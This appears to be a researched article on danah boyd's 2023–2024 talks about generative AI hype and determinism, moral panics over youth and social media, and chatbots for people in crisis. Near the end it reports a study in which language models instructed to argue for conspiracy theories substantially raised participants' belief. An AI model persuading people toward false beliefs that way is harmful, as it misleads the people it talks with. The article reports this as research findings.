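# danah boyd's interviews and talks on generative AI hype, 2023–2024

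## Who danah boyd is and what survives of the talks on AI

danah boyd is an American scholar who studies how technology and society shape each other. Her best-known work is *It's Complicated* (2014), a book about teenagers and social media. She founded the research institute Data & Society in 2013, and by late 2024 she had spent almost sixteen years at Microsoft Research, the research arm of the software company. She writes her name in lower case and has made that spelling her legal name, according to Georgetown University's *Leading Technology and Society Researcher Joins Georgetown for the Year*.

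On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. ChatGPT brought generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code on request, to the general public. Over the next two years, boyd spoke about the reaction in lectures, podcasts and panels. She argued that people who expected AI to bring a golden age and people who expected it to wreck society were both wrong to treat the outcome as settled. Her argument came from two decades of work on other technologies.

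### From computer science to the census

boyd went to Brown University to study mathematics. Her mentor there, the computer scientist Andy van Dam, told her that computer science was mathematics and drew her into computer graphics, she recalled in an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society for computer scientists (ACM (2022) published it in August of that year). As a graduate student at MIT she mapped who talked to whom by email and on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. How much a stranger could infer from those traces both fascinated and disturbed her, and she moved into privacy research. She also worked for several technology companies, among them Intel, Google and Yahoo, according to a biography from the Computer History Museum.

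For her doctorate at Berkeley, boyd meant to leave social media behind and study how teenagers used technology, but the teenagers soon joined MySpace and Facebook, so she followed them there. She now worked as an ethnographer, observing people and talking with them at length in their own surroundings. Adults at the time feared above all that the internet exposed children to bullies and predators. boyd's reply, "It's complicated," became the title of her book. She studied what young people did with the technology and why, whereas much of the public debate started with its effects on them.

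The third body of work concerns the US census. In 2016 boyd began to study what makes people accept data as legitimate, and she spent four years inside the Census Bureau. Her main finding is that people make data rather than simply collect them. She gave an example in *danah boyd on freaks, geeks, queers, and lying to the US Census*, an episode of fellow internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman's podcast, *Reimagining the Internet*. People round their ages, lie about them or guess a neighbour's, even though age ought to be the least controversial number on a census form. As a result, old census records show spikes at 30, 40, 50 and 60, which statisticians have to smooth before the figures look real.

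In the same conversation, boyd told a longer story that is closer to her later talks on AI. Congress used to bargain after each census over how many seats in the House of Representatives each state would get. After the 1920 census the bargaining failed, and the seats stayed where they were for the rest of the decade. In 1929 Congress wrote a formula into law and capped the House at 435 members. boyd argued that the formula moved the political fight elsewhere, such as to the drawing of district boundaries, rather than ending it. She then warned Zuckerman against hoping that "the AI will know", which she saw as the same attempt to settle a political problem by calculation.

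boyd was frank about how she got from the census to AI. People "are not that interested in the esoteric details of the census", she said in an interview published as boyd and Doyuran (2025), *A Sociology of Dragons*; they want a quick opinion on the newest technology. So she wrote a talk on AI out of what the census had taught her, together with earlier work on fairness in algorithms. This background is a strength where the question is how institutions take up a technical system, because boyd had watched one do so for years. It is a weaker basis for claims about language models in particular. Her long fieldwork had been with teenagers and census officials, and AI enters the talks of 2023 and 2024 mostly by analogy. Only later did she turn to research on the AI industry itself: boyd (2026), in *Fake Data, Upcoming Book, and the Political Economy of AI*, listed it among three new projects.

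### Whom boyd worked for

In 2023 and 2024 boyd was a partner researcher at Microsoft Research and a distinguished visiting professor at Georgetown University, which she had joined in 2021 to help build its Center for Digital Ethics. She also advised Data & Society, which she had stopped running day to day some years before. She had been a founding director of Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people in distress by text message, and was still an adviser. That experience is relevant to her later remarks about chatbots and people in crisis. In October 2024 she announced a move to Cornell University, where she is now a professor of communication.

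The job at Microsoft matters most to a reader of the talks. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and was building OpenAI's models into its own products. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, it announced a further investment of several billion dollars. So boyd was advising the public on how to think about a boom from which Microsoft stood to profit. It is hard to say which way such an interest would bias the talks. boyd attacked promises of a golden age, which help sell the products, but also predictions of disaster, which encourage strict regulation. An investor might welcome the second criticism.

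She criticized the industry she worked in. She told Zuckerman that present-day technologies were "entirely entangled with forms of late-stage capitalism" that had exploitation at their core. In her 2023 essay on the AI debate, she wrote that the big AI companies faced fewer checks than NASA. However, the essay names neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, so readers would not learn from it that she worked for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI.

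Companies also helped fund Data & Society in its early years. boyd defended this in the interview with Doyuran, saying that companies had been far more willing than charitable foundations to take a chance on slow, in-depth research. She granted that critics of corporate funding had very good reasons.

### Four terms and an older complaint

boyd's essay *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* defines the terms the talks depend on. Determinism is the belief that "if x, then y", meaning that doing x will inevitably lead to y. In technological determinism, x is a technology and y is a social outcome, which may be good or bad. boyd gives two examples of deterministic claims, that social media will make the world more connected and that it will destroy democracy.

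Solutionism goes a step further. A solutionist believes that a technology will bring about every outcome anyone could want, and is too enamored of it to take in any criticism. For example, a school official might expect chatbot tutors to fix both bad teaching and the gap between rich and poor districts, and treat every doubt as hostility to progress.

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm about one supposed threat, often a new medium said to corrupt the young. Comic books once set off such a panic. A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and money that make it work. The census, for example, needs software, staff who knock on doors, a law that keeps the answers secret and funding from Congress.

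boyd rejects determinism because she sees technology as part of a sociotechnical system. Its effects depend on the rest of that system, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. The same chatbot may affect a hospital that is short of nurses differently from one that is not. In the essay, boyd also rejects the view that anything can happen, and holds that a new technology makes some futures more likely and others less so. Her disagreement with confident forecasters is therefore partly about how certain they are. Someone who gives reasons for putting the chance of an outcome at 95 per cent is not a determinist by her definition, however alarming or cheerful the outcome.

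She already held this view in an ACM interview published on 9 August 2022, less than four months before ChatGPT's release. Asked what she would now study about teenagers and social networks, boyd said that deterministic assumptions frustrated her most, and that "zealots and critics" shared them. Both put technology at the centre of everything, so one group concludes that it is improving the world and the other that it is destroying it. She called technology "a tool and an intervention". People can bet on which futures are probable, she said, but they cannot see the future and can only intervene again.

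The interviewer also asked how society could catch up with the pace of innovation. boyd rejected the premise, saying that life will always change, sometimes because of technology and sometimes because of a pandemic or a private tragedy. She said that societies collapse when people use technologies to rearrange power in oppressive ways, so the response should deal with how society is structured. In the same answer, she said that no technology is neutral and that technologies operating at scale "must be governed", a task she thought markets were unsuited for.

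The date of the interview shows that boyd's later talks were not simply a reaction to the noise around ChatGPT. But it also means that she formed her analysis before ChatGPT appeared, and a pattern learned from MySpace and the census may or may not fit a technology that can write, program and hold a conversation. In the abstract for a November 2024 lecture in London, published by the Information Law and Policy Centre at the University of London (ILPC, 2024), she wrote that the struggle over AI follows "well established patterns", except that policymakers are trying to act before most people have adopted the technology. The abstract leaves open whether the technology itself differs in ways that matter.

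### The appearances of 2023 and 2024

Several of these conversations were mainly about young people, social media or the census, and AI took up a smaller part of them.

| Date | Appearance | What survives | How much concerned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Reimagining the Internet*, podcast with Ethan Zuckerman | Full transcript | One short passage near the end |
| Early 2024 | Conversation with Tressie McMillan Cottom and Janet Vertesi at a Knight Foundation conference | boyd's short summary, with a pointer to a video | Not mentioned in the summary of the conversation |
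| 10 April 2024 | "Bracing for Impact: AI in the Wild", lecture at Georgetown | Abstract | All of it |
| June 2024 | *Peoples & Things*, podcast with Lee Vinsel | Audio and a short description | Not mentioned in the description |
| 12 September 2024 | Panel on online discourse at Harvard | Two news reports | A brief remark on chatbots |
| 18 November 2024 | Talk on responsible AI at the Edinburgh Futures Institute | Descriptions by boyd and her interviewer | All of it |
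| 18 November 2024 | Interview after the Edinburgh talk | Full edited text, published in June 2025 | Part; much of it on US politics and universities |
| 21–22 November 2024 (as announced) | "Interventions Not Solutions in an Era of AI Policymaking", lecture in London | Abstract | All of it |

The three events wholly about AI are the least documented. For the Georgetown lecture, we have the abstract from the Center for Digital Ethics' announcement, and for the London lecture we also have an abstract. Both were written before the events, so they show what boyd planned to say but not which examples she used or how she answered objections from the audience. The Edinburgh talk is somewhat better documented because boyd discussed it at length with Doyuran straight afterwards.

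The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and media research, hosted the early 2024 conversation. In her 21 March blog post *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation*, boyd (2024) told readers they could watch it and summarized it in a few lines about failing systems and harmful technical fixes. She added that her upcoming Georgetown lecture would connect some of these issues to the public debate on AI, which suggests that she had not yet made that connection.

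Of the interviews from these years that are more about boyd's career than the AI debate, the one on *Peoples & Things* is the clearest example. Its host, Lee Vinsel, teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech. The New Books Network's episode page describes a conversation about the origins of *It's Complicated* and boyd's later work on digital infrastructure and the Census Bureau.

The Harvard panel was livestreamed, as the organisers had announced in the Applied Social Media Lab's *Beyond Discourse Dumpster Fires* (2024). The Harvard Gazette's *How to make social media, online life less of ‘dumpster fire’* (2024) and Harvard Law School's *Social media experts discuss moving beyond discourse dumpster fires* also reported on it. Both articles quote boyd's remark that people in crisis are grateful for a human being's time, but in slightly different words, so only the sense of the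 remark is safe to rely on.

Two later sources help fill the gaps. Tech Policy Press printed the full text of boyd's 5 March 2025 talk, *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, which shares the London lecture's theme and sets out the argument step by step. In the same year, EqualAI devoted a whole podcast episode, *AI Literacy Series Ep. 3*, to boyd on AI, which neither Zuckerman's podcast nor Vinsel's had done. Both sources are good evidence of what boyd thought by 2025, but they cannot replace the missing record of what boyd said in 2024. By March 2025 a new US administration had taken office, and boyd had had several more months to revise the argument.

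## Hype and fear as the same mistake: the Georgetown lecture of April 2024

boyd was due to give "Bracing for Impact: AI in the Wild" at Georgetown on the afternoon of 10 April 2024. It was to open a series of Distinguished Lectures at the university's Center for Digital Ethics. No recording or transcript seems to be public.

In the abstract, which the Center for Digital Ethics published beforehand, boyd wrote that the hype and fear-mongering began as soon as ChatGPT came out. The conversation ranged from a life of leisure, with robots doing everyone's bidding, to the destruction of humanity. Commentators also argued about work, creativity and politics, and questions of ethics and accountability soon followed. For more than a year, she wrote, "countless communities" had been rushing to refocus their work on AI, some to join a gold rush and others because they "simply want to be relevant".

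boyd promised to look at how earlier phases of AI had changed work, to discuss how people do ethics during a hype cycle, and to push the audience to resist deterministic thinking. Her one line on ethics is cryptic: the work "requires abstracting away from the moment". She probably meant that anyone who judges AI by this month's product will be out of date before a rule or a policy can take effect. Stepping back has a cost too, since some harms come from one particular product at one particular time.

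Three weeks before the lecture, boyd wrote on her blog that the "techlash", the public backlash against technology companies, tended to be as deterministic as the companies themselves. She had already argued this in full in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*.

### Dating the essay

A copy of the essay in a Harvard news feed is dated 28 January 2024, ten weeks before the lecture, but that is probably the date of the copy rather than of the essay. The feed's list of boyd's posts has a different post for that day and does not include the essay, though it goes back to 26 April 2023. In the essay, boyd says she has just returned from three months mostly offline to find everyone arguing about large language models. She therefore most likely wrote it in early 2023, in the first months of excitement over ChatGPT and about a year before she spoke at Georgetown. The essay is good evidence of how she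 reasoned, but not of what she told the audience there.

boyd had made this complaint as early as 2009, when she told educators that "rejecting technological determinism should be a mantra". She gave the example of laptops, which she said do no good in a classroom if the teacher does not know how to use them. McWilliams (2009) quoted the passage in *why I am a technological determinist* to disagree with it.

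### From certainty to odds

boyd begins the essay by admitting that both the best case and the worst case could happen. She objects to the certainty with which people announce them, the "if x, then y" of her definition.

She argues that people express certainty partly because it is rewarded. Venture capitalists want to hear it in a sales pitch, and so does the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research. Critics have an incentive too, because predictions of ruin appeal to their funders and make "fantastic opinion pieces". Academics dismiss the enthusiasts as ignorant of history, while enthusiasts dismiss the critics as clueless about technology and exclude them from its makers' debates. Most of the money and power is on the enthusiasts' side, so their mistake has different consequences from the critics'. boyd offers no figures for any of this. Incentives may also explain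 why people make a prediction, but they don't show that it is false, since a funder can reward an alarming forecast that turns out to be right.

boyd proposes thinking about technology's social effects in terms of probabilities instead of certainties. In notation that is not hers, let *x* be the arrival of a technology, *y* a social outcome and *c* the circumstances, such as laws, money and institutions. A determinist holds that P(*y* | *x*) = 1, whatever the circumstances. boyd holds that P(*y* | *x*, *c*) differs from P(*y* | not *x*, *c*), and that the size and even the direction of the difference depend on *c*. In her own examples, a bridge changes many lives if it joins two large cities for the first time but few if it leads nowhere, and chemotherapy may be worth its side effects for one patient but not for another.

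boyd uses the cancer drug example to introduce her model of good practice, a doctor choosing a treatment. A wise doctor discusses the odds with the patient without promising a cure, tries a treatment, takes samples, asks how the patient feels, and then decides what to do next. boyd wants the same cycle for AI and complains that hardly anyone has built the means to do it.

The comparison works well for a school district that tries a chatbot tutor in some classes and can stop if the pupils learn less, but it works less well for a whole society. Doctors know the odds because thousands of similar patients have had the treatment, many of them in controlled trials, whereas there is no second society to serve as a control group. Most people affected by AI also never get the chance to consent, as patients do. And a doctor can try again only while the patient is alive; people who fear an AI catastrophe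 worry that society wouldn't get another try either.

boyd adds that determinism is an odd way to talk about AI, since most AI models are themselves probabilistic. A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually picks among the likelier ones. This is a neat irony but a poor argument. Nobody can predict one spin of a roulette wheel, yet a casino's yearly profit is fairly predictable. Unpredictable outputs can still have predictable effects on society.

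Her method is more useful when someone applies it to a single claim. One slogan she lists at the top of the essay, but does not rework, is that large language models will destroy journalism. To rework it, a reader would have to replace "destroy" with something countable, such as a fall in the number of reporters who cover local government. The reader would also have to add a mechanism: chatbots answer questions about the news, fewer readers visit newspaper sites, advertising income falls and editors lay off reporters. This is more likely at a paper that depends on advertising and search traffic and whose articles AI companies use without paying, and less likely at one that depends on subscriptions.

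The restated claim would be that chatbots make local papers funded by advertising more likely to cut reporters over the next five years, unless AI companies pay for what they use. A researcher could test this by comparing staffing at papers that relied heavily on search traffic before 2022 with staffing at papers that did not. If both groups lost reporters at the same pace, chatbots would probably not be the main cause, since newspapers had been shrinking for years before ChatGPT. The slogan can't be tested this way, because its defenders can always say that a surviving newspaper will fail later.

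### Projectories and their checks

boyd does not want people to give up confident visions altogether. She borrows the word "projectory" from Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who use it for a group's projection of its present work into a planned future. Messeri and Vertesi (2015), in *The Greatest Missions Never Flown*, studied two large NASA missions that scientists had proposed again and again since the 1960s and that NASA kept deferring. Neither ever flew. Planetary scientists nevertheless treated them as the destination of all their current work, and so the missions had powerful effects on the field.

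For boyd, a projectory helps a team stay together while money and results are uncertain. She writes that a lot of creativity comes from "delusional thinking" and that she tolerates it more than many social critics do. She sees danger when nobody outside the group can restrain it. NASA has a limited budget and answers to politicians, but she thought the most widely available check on AI companies was damage to their reputation. So their opponents, many of them AI researchers, responded with dark projectories. The two sides then struggled to control the story, and she thought the frenzy did harm well beyond the technology.

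Later writers have examined the companies' visions more closely. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses essays by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei projected that AI-driven growth could raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person to China's present level within a decade. The people whose lives he described had no part in deciding which future was worth building, and the paper argues that such visions narrow the range of other futures that people can propose and defend. The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*, calling a prediction a command disguised as a description. When an executive says that AI will do your job next year, companies that believe the claim buy the product and reorganize, which helps make it true.

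These arguments explain why a forecast is influential better than they explain whether it is accurate. The NASA missions shaped a field without flying, but other ambitious plans, such as the Moon landing, were carried out. An AI company's prediction may be self-serving and influential and still be correct.

### Whom the charge of determinism fits

Many people who warn of an AI catastrophe do not say that it is inevitable. The largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, had 2,778 respondents and included a question about how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave much larger figures. The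 self-selected audience at the Harvard event covered in the paper was far more worried, but even its average estimate beforehand was 50.5 per cent, far from the certainty of "if x, then y".

The charge fits better at the extremes. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 per cent, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. The paper's survey also found that the experts least familiar with basic AI safety concepts were the least worried. This is some evidence against explaining alarm mainly by what funders and newspapers reward. But it does not prove that knowledge causes worry, since people who already worry have more reason to read about safety.

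A person can warn of catastrophe without being certain of it. If the chance of extinction really is 5 per cent, very expensive precautions are justified. boyd's own doctor would not prescribe a drug with a 5 per cent chance of killing the patient unless the disease was more dangerous. Her charge of determinism therefore does not answer the main argument for precaution. To do that, she would have to show that the probability is much lower or that the precautions would do more harm than good.

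Her approach exposes a weakness in how people use the numbers. Many experts give no timeframe, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and "doom" can mean extinction to one and permanent disempowerment to another. The question in the 2023 survey also didn't specify who would build the AI or under what rules. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios for AI catastrophe, asks for more attention to such choices. People make one set of decisions when they invent a technology and another when they decide whether to use it. Those who want to use it may also pay others to invent it. After the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, for example, business and government spent heavily on other sciences with military potential. But forecasters can include such feedback in their models, so this is a reason to improve forecasts rather than abandon them.

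boyd partly concedes the point. She writes in the essay that many of those closest to language models understand that the models have no single future. Her criticism is strongest against slogans, sales pitches and headlines, and weakest against researchers who state their odds and their reasons.

### Bender and Hanna's rejection of the industry's claims

The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are much less open to the industry's visions. They co-wrote *The AI Con*, and in "Generative AI is Not Inevitable", an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, they discussed the harms of generative AI, the industry's unmet promises and ways for people to push back.

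Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth, and Bender calls it a marketing term even then, for an assortment of research problems. Today it covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match faces and produce text. Using one name for all of them suggests that a single technology can do everything. In an interview with KQED, Hanna added to the list the systems that decide who gets social services and the algorithm that picks videos on TikTok.

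boyd's quarrel is with the "then" in "if AI, then y", while Bender's is with the "AI". Bender's point exposes a gap in boyd's essay, which mostly treats AI as one disruption. A county that buys software to sort benefit claims should not trust it more because another program plays good chess. The point has less force against generative AI itself, because one general-purpose model can now translate, write code and interpret images, jobs that once needed separate systems. A case built on unmet promises also ages quickly, and AI systems have become much more capable since 2024, especially in mathematics and programming. boyd's argument is less exposed to that progress, because it does not need the technology to fail.

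But the progress does challenge boyd's thesis. A system's capabilities do not determine what society will do with it. A program that does a lawyer's research may lead firms to hire fewer lawyers, charge less or take on more cases. Still, circumstances may matter less as the technology gets better. Electric light replaced gaslight in monarchies and republics alike. If AI does a job better and at a fraction of the cost, most competing firms will adopt it, and P(*y* | *x*, *c*) will be close to 1 across a wide range of circumstances. Fast progress also leaves less time to watch, evaluate and intervene again, and an AI system that people could not correct would leave none. Another weakness of the thesis is that anyone can say afterwards that the outcome depended on context. The thesis is informative only when someone says beforehand which circumstances matter and how.

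### Inevitability as a business strategy

In her March 2025 speech, boyd used the comparison with doctors to advise policymakers. She told them to stop looking for solutions and instead make interventions, which meant acting, checking whether the action worked, taking account of the setting and adjusting.

The essay had treated talk of inevitability largely as a habit of mind that funders rewarded, but boyd now described it as a strategy. She drew on the social construction of technology, a field that studies how inventions take their final form. Early bicycles, for example, came in many designs, a stage scholars in the field call interpretive flexibility. Rival makers competed until one design became the standard, which the scholars call closure. boyd argued that AI was still at the flexible stage, and that companies declared its future settled so that they could reach closure on their own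 terms. She said that critics who repeat that AI will change everything help the companies, even when they mean it as a warning.

Her main example was the "human in the loop", a rule that a person must be able to overrule an AI system. That person often becomes what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures without having the power to prevent them. boyd contrasted this with Captain Sully, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after geese disabled its engines. He rejected the controllers' advice to glide to a nearby airport, and she credited his knowledge of the area and his unusual experience of flying without autopilot. On this account, a human in the loop helps if that person has the right skills, incentives and authority, which is the kind of conditional reasoning she recommends. She also linked decades of automation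 to an increase in accidents. This was the kind of simple causal story she warns against, and commercial flying became far safer over those decades.

In June 2025 the host of the podcast *AI for All Tomorrows* asked boyd how much agency ordinary people have. She replied that everyone can reject the industry's picture of the future and help keep other possibilities open through what they choose to adopt. Her example, however, was that the VHS videocassette had beaten a better rival (evidently Betamax, though she said "Blu-ray") because people with money and power backed it, which would suggest that viewers had little say. Pinero De Plaza (2026), in *AI is already here*, asks whether the greatest challenge of AI is people's "limited capacity to influence its trajectory", a possibility that boyd's answer did not rule out.

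She was more persuasive on why people use chatbots. She said the main use was "glorified search", because Google's results had become so cluttered that people wanted a quick answer from somewhere else. Others wanted help with an angry letter to a landlord, or a bedtime story at the end of a long day. Investors kept the price below the true cost. A claim about journalism needs to include conditions like these, since a better search engine might keep more readers on newspaper sites. Her observations describe mid-2025, however, and fit less well now that AI systems also carry out long tasks on their own.

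boyd made two forecasts in the same conversation. Asked about AI's novelty, she said that some people wanted to go all in and others wanted abolition, and that the reality would be "somewhere in between". She gave little reason for this, and an outcome is not likelier just because it lies between two opinions. Later she said that current political and economic arrangements made a toxic future "far easier" to reach than a joyful one. That is a claim about odds with a cause attached, as the essay recommends, and a fairly bleak one.

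By 2026 boyd had become harder on the industry. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) argues that the people who fund and build AI benefit from "decoys", which draw critics, journalists and policymakers into helping to create futures that empower the industry. In *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (2026), boyd wrote that tinkering with technical features will not make anyone accountable, and that people have to deal with the political and economic agendas. *Reckoning* also distinguishes the technical systems from the project called AI, which brings her closer to Bender.

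In her abstract for a June 2026 lecture (Oxford Internet Institute, *OII 25th Anniversary Public Lecture. Dreaming of a Networked World*, 2026), she still held that the future was open, writing that what AI will become is "still unknown" and depends on present choices. She also admitted that she and other early believers in the internet had been naive, because they watched what young people and activists did with it and overlooked how the rich and powerful were limiting which futures were possible. On 2 November 2026 she took part in a podcast discussion called "Our AI Moment". The episode list on New Books Network's *About Lee Vinsel* page names her as a participant but does not describe what she said, so it is unclear whether that year's advances had changed her mind.

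## Panic about technology and the needs behind it: a 2023 podcast and a 2024 Harvard panel

The fears for children that boyd had studied in the MySpace years returned in 2023, when American states began to restrict teenagers' use of social media. She took up the argument again in essays and interviews, still starting from what young people wanted from a technology. At Harvard in September 2024, she took the same approach to chatbots.

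### Banning television for the old

boyd's *Protect Elders! Ban Television!!* (2023) opens as satire. Almost 90 per cent of Americans aged 65 and over watch television every day, she reports in mock horror, and before the pandemic they watched for more than seven hours. It is rotting their brains and ruining their friendships. She therefore proposes to forbid it to everyone over 65 and to enforce the ban with face scans and social security numbers. boyd posted the essay on 10 April 2023, a few weeks after Utah passed a law barring minors from social media without a parent's permission.

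Zuckerman began with the essay when boyd joined him on *Reimagining the Internet*. She told him that adults had once feared that sewing machines, and later comic books, would lead young people astray. She went through the current complaints about teenagers and social media, such as misinformation and distraction, and answered each with "same with elders". Zuckerman had seen the double standard in his own class on fixing social media, where seven of twelve student projects aimed to protect children. His students were uneasy about limiting what adults could say or read unless the purpose was to help children.

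boyd also argued that protecting children often serves some other purpose. Moral reformers proposed compulsory high school in the 1880s to shield teenagers from corrupt adults, she said, and got nowhere until the 1920s, when labour unions joined them because they wanted teenagers out of the job market. (In the essay she puts this in the Great Depression.) The story is a good reason to ask who gains from a law. It is a poor reason to reject one, since high school did teenagers a great deal of good whatever the unions wanted from it.

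### Where a problem shows and where it starts

boyd told Zuckerman that people tend to intervene at whatever made a problem visible. Her example was bullying. Years of data showed that it was worse at school than online, yet adults kept insisting on the reverse, because online they could read the insults. The internet "mirrored and magnified" bullying that mostly took place elsewhere.

The pandemic school closures were a natural experiment, but boyd gave two versions of the result. On the podcast she said that online bullying "went through the floor". In the essay, discussing a Centers for Disease Control survey, she wrote that bullying declined at school but did not change online. A fall in online bullying would suggest that quarrels begin at school and spread to the internet, so that fixing schools would fix both, whereas no change suggests that online bullying can continue without school.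 The essay's version is safer, and it supports only the weaker claim that school is a major source of cruelty in its own right.

Magnifying a problem is also an effect of technology. A message that a child receives at home and the whole class can see may hurt more than the same words spoken in a school corridor. That would be a reason to act online even if the quarrel began at school.

boyd acknowledged that young people's mental health problems were real, telling Zuckerman that suicidal thoughts and attempts among them were rising. But divorce, a parent's lost job and unstable working hours also affect children, and the effects of a national crisis can appear years later. In the essay, she guaranteed that there were examples of social media causing distress and examples of it making distress visible. Elezea's *Struggling with a Moral Panic Once Again* (2024) quotes her later description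 of young people's troubles as "ecological", meaning that they come from all of a child's surroundings.

She proposed free counselling, a stronger social safety net and privacy laws for all ages. In *Techno-legal Solutionism* (2024), she and María Angel criticized the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill in Congress, for assuming that companies could remedy bullying and mental distress by designing their products better. Her proposals would help many children, but they are expensive and slow, while the parent of an unhappy teenager can take away a phone immediately.

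### The census and the hope that AI will know

AI came up late in the podcast, when Zuckerman asked for other cases in which data serve as infrastructure, as census figures do for elections and federal funding. boyd had just described an acting director of the Census Bureau announcing that the United States had 331,449,281 people on 1 April 2020. Nobody could know that figure exactly, since people are born and die during the count. She then asked how anyone can make decisions with uncertain knowledge, and warned against hoping that "the AI will know". She said AI would be full of the same problems.

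She said nothing more about AI, and she conflated two kinds of problem. Some census questions, such as how many people the count missed, have a true answer that is hard to find. A better statistical model, with or without AI, can narrow the uncertainty. Other questions can't be answered from the data, such as how many seats the House of Representatives should have. That depends on what people want from the House, and someone would still have to choose the goal for a more capable system. boyd's warning holds for this second kind of question no matter what AI learns to do. For the first kind, it is a warning about false precision and will matter less as the systems improve.

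### What boyd said at Harvard

The panel on 12 September 2024 was about repairing online discussion. Its moderator, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, joked that people don't know what they want from digital governance, don't trust anyone to provide it, want it now, and then ask whether AI can scale it.

boyd's reply concerned young people in distress. Before the pandemic, she said, crisis workers tried to connect them with "noncustodial adults", such as teachers, coaches and pastors, who care about a child without having a parent's power. After it, far fewer young people had even one such adult. According to the Harvard Gazette, she suggested that a chatbot would probably not fill the gap. People in crisis are grateful that a person, even a stranger, has given them time, and that "will never be replaced".

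She had taken this position years before ChatGPT. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) recalled a board meeting at the charity where someone asked whether software should handle some of the conversations. "Absolutely not", she replied; her rule was "augmentation not automation". She was a founding director and chaired the board from June 2020 until January 2021. The charity did use software to decide whom to answer first when too many people wrote at once, and she worried that its signals could be biased.

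The same post was an apology of sorts. The charity had shared conversation data, with identifying details removed, with Loris.ai, a for-profit company started by the charity's founder and partly owned by the charity. boyd had voted for the arrangement because she hoped it would spread the counsellors' skills, and wrote that she would not do so again. Her years at the charity gave her close knowledge of what people in crisis ask for. They also committed her to a service that relied on human volunteers, who she said could not be replaced and who were its worst shortage.

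### Pennycook's chatbot

Gordon Pennycook, a Cornell psychologist with a more hopeful story about AI, sat beside her on the panel. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), he and two colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, give their evidence for it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with GPT-4 Turbo, the language model behind DebunkBot. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The model responded to each person's evidence over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average.

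In the first experiment, belief fell by 21 per cent among people who discussed their theory and by 1 per cent in the control group. In the second, the falls were 19 per cent and 3 per cent. Follow-ups of the first group after ten days and two months found no significant rebound. Pennycook told the audience that nearly a quarter of participants no longer held their belief. More exactly, 27 per cent of those treated in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2 per cent of the controls.

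Those figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. *Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern in 2026 after the authors found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. They had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, according to Phelan's summary of the notice. In September 2026 the authors added a correction to their data archive (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The correction gives samples of 748 and 1,346 people and an average reduction that is still about 20 per cent.

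Later experiments support the basic result. *Just the facts* tested eight variations of the conversations with 1,297 people and found that the effect held in most of them. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) described a follow-up in which chatbots also weakened belief in emerging theories.

But the same method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against a theory with 3,996 participants who were unsure about it. The models raised belief substantially as well as lowering it, and people rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. Telling the models to say only accurate things greatly weakened the false persuasion, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to attempt it. A chatbot's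 effect on belief therefore depends heavily on who instructs it and under what rules, much as boyd would expect.

This is consistent with her remark about people in crisis, because evidence can address a conspiracy theorist's factual claims, but someone who feels that nobody cares about them may not lack facts.

### Relief and attention

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot can relieve symptoms. They gave about half of 210 adults four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, and put the others on a waiting list. The participants had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points among users and 2.6 points among those waiting. Users also rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate their bond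 with a therapist.

This is good evidence that chatbots can help. However, it doesn't compare Therabot with a person who listens, and none of the participants were children. Staff also monitored the conversations so that they could step in.

The attention boyd described differs from relief because part of its value comes from what the giver sacrifices. A program that can talk to millions of people at once gives up nothing, however kind its words, unlike a volunteer who spends an evening answering a stranger. Rubin and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, across nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants found replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

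So boyd was probably right about what people value, at least for now. Her "never" is harder to defend, because children who grow up confiding in chatbots may come to feel differently. It is also the kind of certainty she criticizes in other people's forecasts. And someone who writes at three in the morning, when every counsellor is busy, may have only a chatbot to talk to.

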